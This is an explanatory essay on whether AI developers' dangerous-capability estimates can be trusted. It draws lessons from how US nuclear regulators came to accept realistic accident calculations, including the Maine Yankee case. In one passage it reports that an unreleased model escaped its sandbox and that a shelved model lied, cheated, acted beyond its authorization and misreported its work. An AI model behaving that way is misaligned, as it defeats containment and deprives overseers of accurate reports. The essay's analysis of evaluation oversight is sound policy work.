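# Can AI developers be trusted to estimate their own models' dangerous capabilities realistically?

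## Conservative and realistic estimates, and why the estimator's interests matter

AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish claims about what they find. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes one such test, the capability evaluation, as covering what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected network. Whether the model is inclined to do harm is a separate question, since an obedient model can be dangerous if its user intends harm. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) had already distinguished "dangerous capability evaluations" from "alignment evaluations", which test a model's propensity to use its abilities for harm.

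A score on such a test depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or computing time.

Developers' safety policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or further analysis become compulsory. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

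In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had Critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical. The August step was a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as above a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. Developers have also made such classifications for biological weapons capabilities.

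The public learns about these judgements mostly from system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a model and reports the model's tests and the safety conclusions. A risk report is longer, appears periodically, and makes a case for how large the risks from a developer's models are.

### One score, two decisions

A conservative estimate uses deliberately unfavourable assumptions, so the truth is very unlikely to be worse. A best estimate plus uncertainty is the most realistic value anyone can calculate, given with a range that the decision-maker compares with the safety limit.

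In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks and the model completes 45. The developer's safety policy sets the threshold at 60%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 / 100}$, or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 35% to 55%, entirely below the threshold. Under the realistic rule, the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

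Now suppose the policy fixes some unfavourable assumptions in advance. It counts near misses as successes, which adds 8 points, and assumes that attackers with better tools will add 10. It also uses the top of the sampling range, which adds another 10. The total is 73, well above the threshold, so the stronger safeguards are compulsory. If the developer argued away the near misses, the total would still be 65, and arguing away the better tools instead would leave it at 63.

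The realistic answer is less robust. A careful analyst would object that 45 is the score with this month's tools, and that a realistic figure should include what better tools would add. Suppose the analyst guesses that they would add 5 points, with a standard error of 5. The centre moves to 50, the two errors combine to $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7$, and the range becomes 36 to 64. With the same test and the same rule, the developer can no longer rule the capability out. A judgement about tools changed the decision, and the developer knows far more than anyone else about whether that judgement was fair.

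Conservative estimates also have drawbacks. If the model's true ceiling was 50, the figure of 73 caused a delay and blocked legitimate security researchers unnecessarily. Conservative figures are also a poor guide to whether one model is more dangerous than the last. Somebody still has to choose the unfavourable assumptions, but a regulator or a company can do that once, in public, before anyone knows which model the choice will disadvantage. A realistic estimate needs fresh judgements every time, usually from people who know what they stand to lose from the answer.

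### Where the developer has discretion

A developer can move a realistic estimate at five points without anyone making a false statement.

1. The choice of test. Every test is a stand-in for some harm in the world. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, described work with a team at Anthropic that was trying to show that a model would not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions, and called this "a really hard claim to support". Standard practice was to use particular tasks, such as persuading a person to give $20 to charity. If a model scores 45 on one reasonable set of tasks and 58 on another, the developer can defend either as the better stand-in.

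2. Elicitation effort. A team can spend a week on prompts and tools, or three months. It can train the model further on similar tasks, or decide that this would not reflect ordinary use. More work mostly raises the score, so a decision to stop, which may look like nothing more than budgeting, holds the estimate down.

3. The comparison group. Some tests measure how much a model adds to what people could do anyway. Suppose 60% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with the model's help. If 25% of a comparison group succeed with a search engine alone, the model multiplies success by 2.4. Let the comparison group use last year's AI models as well, so that 40% of them succeed, and the factor drops to 1.5. Both comparisons answer a sensible question.

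4. The wording of the threshold. In describing the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI wrote of "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Somebody has to decide what counts as novel, and how hard a hardened target is. The developer can also rewrite the text. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI regarded its original framework, largely written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. That was probably true, and revisions of this kind are necessary. They also mean that the company under test holds the pen.

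5. Which runs the developer reports. Software crashes, some tasks turn out to be broken, and by release day a model exists in many versions. There can be a good reason for leaving out each run, and the reasons can still lean one way.

Readers of the published documents can rarely see how a developer used this freedom. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, from developers and outside testers, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so an evaluation may be good even if its report discloses little, but an outsider has no way to tell.

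### The arithmetic of picking the best run

Selective reporting is the one kind of discretion whose effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests $N$ equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The chance that every score is less than $z$ standard deviations above the true level is $\Phi(z)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 27 versions, this chance is one half when $\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/27} \approx 0.975$, or $z \approx 1.95$. The highest score therefore has a median 1.95 standard deviations above the true level and a slightly higher mean, at 2.0. So a developer that publishes only the best of 27 scores will typically report a level about two standard deviations too high, even though each test was honest.

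The expected excess grows fastest over the first few versions. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two versions, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten, and only 2.25 with fifty.

The number 27 comes from Meta's testing on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models, under an arrangement that let developers withhold the weaker scores. To measure the effect directly, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them.

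The size of the advantage is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20 variants. The same level of noise could not produce both. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, that the identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain, and that the true benefit is around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It added that picking the best variant partly means finding a better model, which is the purpose of a leaderboard.

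Arena is right about the 100 points. A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 20 points by luck. But if the two copies differed only by chance, that supports the critics, because a developer who tests many variants and keeps the best score benefits from chance differences, and four competitors fell within the 17-point gap. Both parties had a stake. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the same leaderboard.

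Developers may still test several variants in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score, and the leaderboard did not adopt that. It changed its policy so that, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* stood in October 2026, a model that was tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its public release. This is a good remedy because the new votes are independent of the luck in the earlier tests, so the excess shrinks as they come in. Dangerous-capability tests have no such stream of new data, since nobody recruits another few hundred novices for a biology trial once the model is on sale.

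On those tests, developers are also usually tempted to report low scores. In the hypothetical hacking case, a developer that ran five separate sets of 100 tasks and reported only the lowest score would understate the model's true success rate by about 6 percentage points on average. If the true rate were 51%, the developer would report about 45% and the model would pass. The model would not pass if the developer ran one set and honestly reported a score of 51% with a range reaching 61%.

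### Testing too little

A developer can get a low figure without hiding any runs, simply by putting little effort into its tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish only lower bounds, because a success proves that the model has the ability but a failure may reflect weak prompts or poor tools. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, which exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on one benchmark. When Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Few gaps are likely to be that wide, and the example is old for this field, but a 5-point margin for sampling error would not have covered the difference.

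*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, takes a more relaxed view and accepts weak elicitation if the developer leaves a large enough buffer below the threshold. This in effect puts a conservative margin back into a realistic estimate. But the post concedes that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable, so nobody knows how big the buffer should be. One reader commented under the post that they would suspect anyone who skipped fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) of not wanting to find the model's full capabilities.

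Searching through many set-ups is closer to a duty in a danger test, because a determined attacker will search too, though it is bad practice on a leaderboard. A tester can avoid the selection error by using one batch of tasks to find the strongest set-up and a fresh batch to measure it.

### What the developer stands to gain and lose

When a model is near a threshold, its developer has a financial incentive to prefer the lower estimate. Safeguards require staff and computing power and annoy paying customers, and a delay may let a rival take the market. OpenAI addressed this last concern in its April 2025 policy, which says it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risk landscape has changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions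 are real constraints, but the clause still ties OpenAI's requirements to the conduct of its least careful competitor.

Further from a threshold, commercial incentives can push a developer's estimates up instead of down, because impressive capabilities help sell a model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing Astra as "state-of-the-art" in several areas, including cybersecurity. Cybersecurity skill helps sell a model even though the system card treats it as a hazard. An outsider therefore cannot correct a developer's estimate by assuming that it is always too low.

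Developers also have reasons to be candid. A company that understates a danger and then causes a disaster faces lawsuits and the loss of its customers' trust. The law now imposes some duties too, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. Many of the people who run the tests took the job because the risks worry them, and they can object, resign or talk to a journalist.

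Developers do sometimes act against their short-term interest. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the release. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization"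 and on how it reported its work to users. The Journal reported more deception than in the model's predecessor. The decision came just before OpenAI's conference for software developers, where it has launched products before.

The episode counts in OpenAI's favour, though it bears only indirectly on capability estimates because the fault was in the model's behaviour and did not involve a capability threshold. Customers would soon have noticed an assistant that misreported its own work, so OpenAI had both reputational and safety reasons to make the same choice, and it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which reduced the loss. A borderline score on a weapons evaluation is a harder test of a developer's integrity, because no customer will complain that the score was too low.

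On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper treats the structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power as an ideal and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI. US nuclear regulators began with conservative accident rules, which limit the estimator's discretion, and later accepted realistic calculations from the companies they licensed. They therefore had to decide in practice what must be in place before a realistic estimate is safe to accept, a question AI policy has so far left open.

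## How US nuclear regulators came to accept realistic accident calculations

Commercial reactors in the United States cool their fuel with water. The fuel sits in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. In a loss-of-coolant accident, such as when a large pipe breaks, water boils and pours out faster than the ordinary pumps can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Very hot zirconium also reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and leaves the cladding brittle. Every plant has an emergency core cooling system that injects water to cool the fuel before it breaks up.

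Nobody can test that system by cutting the main pipe of a working power station. Instead, the plant's owner or the company that supplies its fuel has to calculate what would happen, using a computer program called an accident code. Both gain from a lower calculated temperature, because it can justify running the reactor at higher power.

### The 1974 rule

US regulators adopted the emergency cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46, in January 1974 after long public hearings, and its main limits have not changed since. The current text, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding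 around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it. Owners must meet these limits for a range of pipe breaks, up to one that severs the largest pipe and lets water out of both ends.

Until 1988 the calculation had to follow Appendix K, a set of mostly pessimistic assumptions. According to the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models*, the analyst assumes that the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, and that the fission products give off 1.2 times the heat listed in a 1971 industry standard. (An owner with accurate enough instruments may now use less than 1.02.) Together, these two factors make the decay heat about 22% higher than the standard's figure for a reactor at its licensed power. The analyst must also assume the most damaging single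 failure of emergency equipment.

Two other assumptions in Appendix K turned out to matter a great deal. During blowdown, the first phase of the accident, the pressure falls and steam rushes towards the break. The steam can carry emergency water out before it reaches the core, which engineers call bypass. Appendix K requires the analyst to assume that all the emergency water injected during the bypass period is lost through the break. The analyst must also assume that once a spot on a fuel rod has dried out, it stays dry for the rest of blowdown, even if the calculated conditions there would justify rewetting.

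Appendix K calculations gave an upper bound on peak temperature. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, an article from the reactor vendor Combustion Engineering, described the Appendix K model as inappropriate for showing what would really happen in an accident, and added that no quantitative assessment of its conservatism was available. If a plant's bound was 2,100°F, the real peak might have been 1,900°F or 1,200°F, and the peak at another plant with the same bound could have been several hundred degrees higher or lower. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, notes that conservative models can also give misleading sequences of events and unrealistic timings, which is a serious fault if anyone wants to use them to write operators' instructions.

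An Idaho laboratory made an early attempt to measure the margin in 1977. Its analysts ran the licensing calculation, then removed five of the conservative assumptions one at a time and recalculated. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) reports that the peak temperature during reflood, the later phase in which water rises back through the core, fell by about 700°F (390°C). The peak during blowdown hardly changed. A 700°F margin is very large against a limit of 2,200°F, but both the original and the reduced temperatures were computed, so the accuracy of the figure depended on the code.

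### What the tests found

Governments paid for most of the experiments that could settle the matter. Semiscale was a small rig that used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) was a real reactor with a thermal power of 50 megawatts, built so that its operators could deliberately cause the accident in it.

In LOFT's first two large-break experiments with a nuclear core, L2-2 and L2-3, the fuel rods became wet again across the whole core early in the accident, before the emergency system started. Appendix K forbade analysts to assume this rewetting. Leach and Linebarger concluded in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that the rewetting limited the fuel temperature, and that the analytical models had predicted the temperatures only conservatively and needed improvement.

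One reasonable objection to this finding was that the thermometers on the outside of the cladding might have helped to cool it. A later and harsher experiment, L2-5, cut power to the coolant pumps within a second of the break and delayed the emergency water. The cladding peaked at 1,078 K (about 1,480°F), and no fuel rod ruptured. The thermometers turned out to have only a minor effect. Engineers had also calculated the peak before the experiment and came very close, which is much better evidence for their code than a match found afterwards. They had, however, missed some cooling from the top of the core and underestimated the speed of reflooding.

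LOFT was still far smaller than a commercial plant, and bypass depends on size. Steam can blow water out of a narrow vessel, but in a wide one the water may fall past the steam. Germany, Japan and the United States studied the effect of size in the 2D/3D programme, which cost about $500 million. Germany built a full-scale reactor vessel with four cooling loops and a device that fed in steam and water in place of a core. Japan ran two facilities with about 2,000 electrically heated rods each, and the United States supplied instruments and its accident code, TRAC.

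The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (1993) reports that bypass depended on where the emergency water entered the vessel. Almost all the water that entered next to the broken pipe was lost, while most of the water that entered further round reached the bottom. The bottom of the vessel was full before the pressure had finished falling, which eliminated a potential heat-up of 100°C. However, boiling and escaping steam lowered the water level later in the accident, which raised the peak temperature by an estimated 15°C.

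Research also found a mistake in the conservative method. Appendix K listed a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow as an acceptable way to calculate heat transfer, but under some conditions it overestimated the cooling. The NRC removed the formula from the list when it changed the rule (Federal Register, 1988), but let existing licensing models keep it because they were still very conservative overall. A model would lose this permission once other changes had lowered its calculated temperature by 50°F or more. The NRC knew that the overall margin was large only because it had compared the licensing models with its own realistic codes.

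### From an interim policy to a new rule

By the early 1980s some plant owners were asking for relief from operating limits that came from Appendix K. In a November 1983 paper, SECY-83-472, the NRC's staff told the Commissioners how it planned to respond. According to the NRC's *Item C-4*, the policy let companies use statistical analysis to justify relaxing every conservatism except those that Appendix K required. This was useful because the vendors' models were considerably more conservative than regulations required. The staff accepted an estimate of the 95th percentile of the temperature, the value that the real temperature would stay below 95% of the time.

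General Electric was first, with a method called SAFER/GESTR that the NRC licensed in 1985. Jesse Ebersole, writing as chairman of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, supported General Electric's revision but asked the staff to keep reviewing all such proposals carefully.

The NRC proposed a full change in March 1987 and published the final rule in September 1988. The limits stayed the same. An owner could keep using Appendix K indefinitely or submit a realistic calculation that it had compared with experiments, along with an estimate of the uncertainty. The owner had to account for that uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits.

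Money was part of the reason. The NRC put the value of a 5% power increase at between $18 million and $127 million per plant. One objector called the rule illegal because it rested solely on cost savings, and saw nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied in the Federal Register that large margins had served the public well in 1974, when uncertainty was great, but that keeping them after research had reduced the uncertainty would divert effort from more useful safety work. That argument seems right, but it depends entirely on whether the tests really had reduced the uncertainty.

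Commissioner Asselstine had also asked whether the rule should contain an explicit extra margin, and whether an independent body such as the American Physical Society should review its technical basis. The NRC declined to do either. Its advisory committee and a second group of outside experts had already reviewed the proposed method for calculating uncertainty and generally favoured it, though some reviewers doubted that anyone could carry out a complete demonstration. An anonymous person in the industry wrote that expert insiders would be afraid to comment. The NRC dismissed this for lack of supporting evidence, although such fear could itself explain the lack. Nineteen commenters from the industry supported the change.

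The NRC also argued that a large pipe break was so improbable that the choice of method would have little effect on public risk. It was therefore trusting realistic calculations where it thought a mistake would do little harm.

The NRC was stricter about errors. Some companies wanted to report only the errors in their codes that made the accident look too mild. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. The rule requires a report within 30 days when the sizes of errors and changes, ignoring their signs, add up to more than 50°F. If a vendor finds one error of +60°F and another of −55°F, the net effect is only 5°F, but the total under the rule is 115°F, so the vendor has to report. Smaller errors go into an annual report. The rule was still looser than the staff's previous threshold of 20°F.

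In May 1989, the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157) explained what the agency would accept as realistic. Models should predict the mean of the experimental data instead of a bound on it. Leaving out a physical effect should normally widen the stated uncertainty. Analysts need not combine conditions that cannot occur together, such as the uneven power of fresh fuel and the decay heat of old fuel. If a calculation goes beyond the conditions the experiments covered, the analyst has to judge how that affects the result and include the effect in the uncertainty.

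### The regulator's own demonstration

In 1988 hardly anyone had calculated the uncertainty in a computer code's accident predictions for a full-size plant. The NRC paid a group from national laboratories, MIT and a consulting firm to work out a method and try it. Boyack and colleagues describe the trial and the 14 steps of the method, which is called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU).

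The group began with one accident at one plant, a large break in a pipe that carries cool water into the vessel of a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops. Such an accident involves too many physical phenomena to study them all, so experts listed them and ranked them by their effect on the cladding temperature. Six ranked highest, including the flow through the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and bypass.

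They then froze the code at TRAC version 14.3, making no further changes so that earlier checks would still apply to the program. They reviewed its documentation to see whether it could handle the phenomena on the list, and found gaps. For instance, it had no model of nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water.

The next step was to compare the calculations with experiments. An accident code divides a reactor into blocks and calculates the conditions in each, and the choice of blocks can change the result. CSAU requires the same scheme for the experiments and the plant, so an analyst can't use one that fits the data well and then switch to another for the plant.

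The tests also had to cover several sizes. The group had bypass data from models at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 of full scale, and from the full-scale German vessel. TRAC overestimated how much emergency water reached the bottom of the small models and underestimated it for the full-scale vessel. Someone who had checked only the small models would have concluded that the code's bypass predictions were too optimistic, when for a real plant they were too pessimistic.

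To quantify the remaining uncertainties, the group gave each important quantity a range and treated every value within it as equally likely, since the experiments gave no reason to prefer any other distribution. They then fitted simple formulas to 184 calculated peak temperatures, most of them from runs that changed two or three quantities at once. The formulas were quick enough to evaluate for 50,000 random combinations of values, which gave a 95th percentile for each of the three temperature peaks in the accident. The group added separate allowances for whatever the random draws did not cover.

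| Temperature peak | 95th percentile from the random draws | Separate allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowdown | 1,447°F | +110°F | 1,557°F |
| First reflood peak | 1,399°F | +84°F | 1,483°F |
| Second reflood peak | 1,336°F | +236°F | 1,572°F |

The answer was therefore 1,572°F, which is 628°F below the limit.

The largest allowance for the second reflood peak, 160°F, was for an error in the code, which applied a heat transfer formula in a way that overstated the cooling. The group added another 106°F for steam that obstructs the returning water, which TRAC modelled poorly, and 18°F for the nitrogen. It subtracted 34°F because the code's treatment of bypass was too pessimistic at full scale, and 14°F as a correction for the hottest part of the core. If the code had not been frozen, the group could have repaired the error and published a lower number. Instead, it disclosed the error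 and added the 160°F to its result.

The trial covered only one accident at one plant, and it calculated only the temperature, on the grounds that the cladding stayed too cool for oxidation or hydrogen to matter. It still relied heavily on experts' judgement to choose the ranking and justify the ranges, but each judgement was written down, so other engineers could dispute it.

### The 59-run rule

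The CSAU trial used fitted formulas because the code was slow, but such formulas become unwieldy as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Most later methods avoid them by using a result the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

The analyst gives every uncertain input a range and a distribution, draws a value for all of them at random, and runs the code. By definition, a run has a 95% chance of landing below the 95th percentile of everything the code could produce. With $n$ independent runs, the chance that all of them land below it is $0.95^n$. The chance that the highest run lies above it is therefore

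$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

The chance that at least one run reaches the 95th percentile is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. So after 59 runs the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the highest calculated temperature is at least as high as the 95th percentile. The plant passes if that temperature is below 2,200°F. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain.

The two 95% figures are easy to confuse. The first is the share of possible accident outcomes that are no hotter than the percentile. The second is the confidence that the hottest of 59 random runs reaches that percentile, since all 59 might happen to be mild.

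Glaeser, who worked at the German reactor safety organisation GRS, describes a long dispute about whether an analyst needs more runs when several limits apply at once, such as those on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. His colleague Krzykacz-Hausmann proposed counting only whether a run meets all the limits. If fewer than 95% of possible outcomes met them all, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be below $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, so 59 runs are still enough if every run meets all the limits.

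The rule limits the risk of getting a low figure by chance, but a motivated analyst can still get one by choosing among results. If a company makes five separate sets of 59 runs and submits the set with the lowest maximum, the chance that this figure reaches the 95th percentile is $0.952^5$, about 78%. Picking the best of several leaderboard scores is the same selection error. The remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and report the first set.

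If the range for an input is too narrow, all 59 runs will have the same error, and adding more runs won't correct it. Glaeser considers the ranges much more important than the shape of the distributions. Differences in the ranges are also one reason different teams get different answers for the same accident.

### The industry's methods

Westinghouse and others began using realistic methods for large breaks in the mid-1990s. The NRC licensed a method based on random runs from the vendor AREVA in 2003, and Westinghouse's version, ASTRUM, in 2004. It did not accept a Siemens method that used the differences between calculated and measured results in whole-accident experiments directly as the uncertainty. The NRC was concerned that two errors in a code might cancel in an experiment but not in a plant, and asked for an analysis that followed each uncertainty from input to output.

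Plant owners were also slow to adopt realistic calculations. When the NRC revised the 1.02 power assumption in 2000, most emergency cooling evaluations still followed Appendix K. A realistic analysis cost money, and owners had little reason to buy one if their plants already met the limits comfortably.

Westinghouse's more recent Full Spectrum LOCA (loss-of-coolant accident) method, or FSLOCA, uses one code for the whole range of break sizes. Analysts had traditionally used separate codes for small and large breaks because the physics differs. In a small break, the pressure falls slowly, and water in a U-shaped section of pipe can trap steam, which pushes the water level down into the core until the steam breaks through. A large break empties the vessel too quickly for this to matter much.

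Its developers followed the process in Regulatory Guide 1.203, which *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US* describes as a refinement of CSAU. ("BEPU" is best estimate plus uncertainty.) The process first defines the purpose of the analysis and the quantities used to judge the results, then identifies the parts of the plant and the phenomena that the code must represent. In *System Level Phenomena Observed in the Westinghouse Full Spectrum LOCA Methodology*, Shockling, Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011) explain that they ranked each phenomenon as high, medium, low or irrelevant for each period of the accident. The NRC had reviewed Westinghouse's earlier ranking for large breaks, and independent experts had reviewed the one for small breaks. In the paper's example, a three-loop plant with typical input values, the larger breaks produced the higher temperatures.

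### What was in place when the NRC said yes

The companies and the regulator were arguing about cladding temperature, a physical quantity that an instrument can measure in a test, and the amendment left the limit at 2,200°F. A regulator can still choose the wrong limit. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria because research had found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle. McCree (2016), in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, sent the Commissioners a draft final rule, but the old numbers were still in the regulation in July 2026. That is slow, perhaps too slow, but no company could change the limit itself, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own capability thresholds.

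Steam and zirconium also behave the same way from one decade to the next, so a LOFT experiment was still good evidence when the NRC licensed ASTRUM. The NRC was careful where the material might differ. When three commenters asked it to extend the 1988 rule to other zirconium alloys, it said this needed a separate rulemaking. The results of a dangerous-capability test on last year's AI model stay useful for a much shorter time.

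The NRC could also draw on test data that no single vendor owned, much of it publicly funded. The NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, which supported the amendment, has 736 references. A vendor could argue that a particular test did not apply to its plant, but it could not suppress a test whose results it disliked. Testing also came before the amendment. When the objector who complained about cost savings pointed out that full-scale data on bypass were not yet complete, the NRC could answer that the small-scale work was done and that the one full-scale test so far had shown more margin than expected.

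A company's method was also clearly defined. It consisted of a particular version of a code, its documentation, and a procedure for using it, all of which the NRC had reviewed. The effect of any later change on the calculated temperature could be measured in degrees, and the company had to report it. The Maine Yankee plant became the test of how well this worked in practice.

Finally, the NRC could do the calculation itself, because it had conservative and realistic versions of its own codes. It had also developed CSAU partly to audit companies' submissions. The Federal Register notice cites twenty years of experience and calls independent analysis with independent methods "the most effective way" to review a company's work. The NRC forecast a modest workload of three or four general methods under the new rule, each taking about one staff year to review.

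## Maine Yankee and the policing of approved accident codes

Maine Yankee was a single-reactor nuclear plant near Wiscasset, Maine. Its owner, the Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company, relied on a Massachusetts firm, Yankee Atomic Electric Company, for its accident calculations. The plant never had a licence based on realistic calculations. The emergency cooling analysis that got it into trouble was meant to follow the conservative Appendix K rules, with one small exception. The case is still a good test of the NRC's system, because the NRC had approved the code on certain conditions and took almost seven years to notice that the company had not met them.

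### What a lower temperature is worth

A plant's licence caps the heat its reactor may produce. Running the reactor at higher power produces more decay heat, which tends to raise the calculated peak temperature in an accident. Anything that lowers the calculated temperature therefore gives the operator room to request a higher cap, whether or not it makes the plant safer.

Maine Yankee's 1972 licence limited the plant to 2,440 megawatts of heat, according to an NRC order in the Federal Register (1996). At the owner's request, the NRC raised the limit to 2,630 megawatts in 1978 and to 2,700 in July 1989. Together the increases came to nearly 11%, or roughly 85 megawatts of electricity from the same reactor.

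An owner can also raise a reactor's licensed power without changing the accident model. In 2000 the NRC let owners with better instruments replace Appendix K's 2% allowance for instrument error with a smaller one. Under the old rule, the owner of a 2,700-megawatt plant had to calculate the accident at 1.02 × 2,700 = 2,754 megawatts. If the owner shows that its instruments are accurate to 0.6%, the same calculation supports a licensed power of 2,754 / 1.006 ≈ 2,738 megawatts, 38 more than before. The calculated temperature stays the same, so the safety of the change depends on whether the 0.6% is correct. If the true error were 1.5%, the reactor could be producing 2,779 megawatts, more than the accident calculation covered.

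### A code approved on twelve conditions

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's staff worried that a small break might be more dangerous than a large one. The agency asked plant owners to justify or replace their methods for analyzing small breaks, and then to submit calculations for their own plants. Yankee Atomic adapted a code from a national laboratory in Idaho and called the result RELAP5YA. *Issuance of Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (Collins, 1997) dates the code's submission to January 1983 and its approval for Maine Yankee to January 1989.

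The approval carried twelve conditions. Among other things, the company had to justify its choice of options and how it divided parts of the reactor into blocks, and analyze a range of break sizes, including the worst one. The calculations for the plant itself were due within a year.

The NRC treated this deadline as met after a telephone call. On 5 May 1989 a Maine Yankee manager told the NRC's project manager for the plant that RELAP5YA was operational and that the company would use it for the next load of fuel. Three days later the project manager wrote in a letter that this "constitutes implementation" and closed the item. *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (Thompson, 1997) reproduces the letter. Two months later the NRC approved the increase to 2,700 megawatts, which relied on an older model from the vendor Combustion Engineering. The company did not use RELAP5YA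 for either of the next two loads of fuel. It finished its first analysis with the code in 1993 and did not submit that analysis for review.

### The anonymous letter

On 4 December 1995 the NRC received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be an employee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Probe of Maine Nuclear Plant*. The writer alleged that managers at Yankee Atomic knew a proper analysis with RELAP5YA would show the emergency cooling system failing the requirements at both of the higher power levels, and that they had misled the NRC to get the second increase. The writer also accused the firm of leaving the heat in the steam generators out of another calculation, to hide that an accident could raise the pressure in the containment building above its design limit.

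An NRC team arrived at Yankee Atomic's offices a week later and spent four days there while two State of Maine employees watched. On 3 January 1996 the NRC ordered the plant to stay at or below its original 2,440 megawatts. It found that the company had not satisfied five of the twelve conditions and had not shown that the code worked for all small breaks. The NRC also lowered the permitted pressure in the containment building during normal operation, because at the old limit the calculated accident pressure exceeded the design value.

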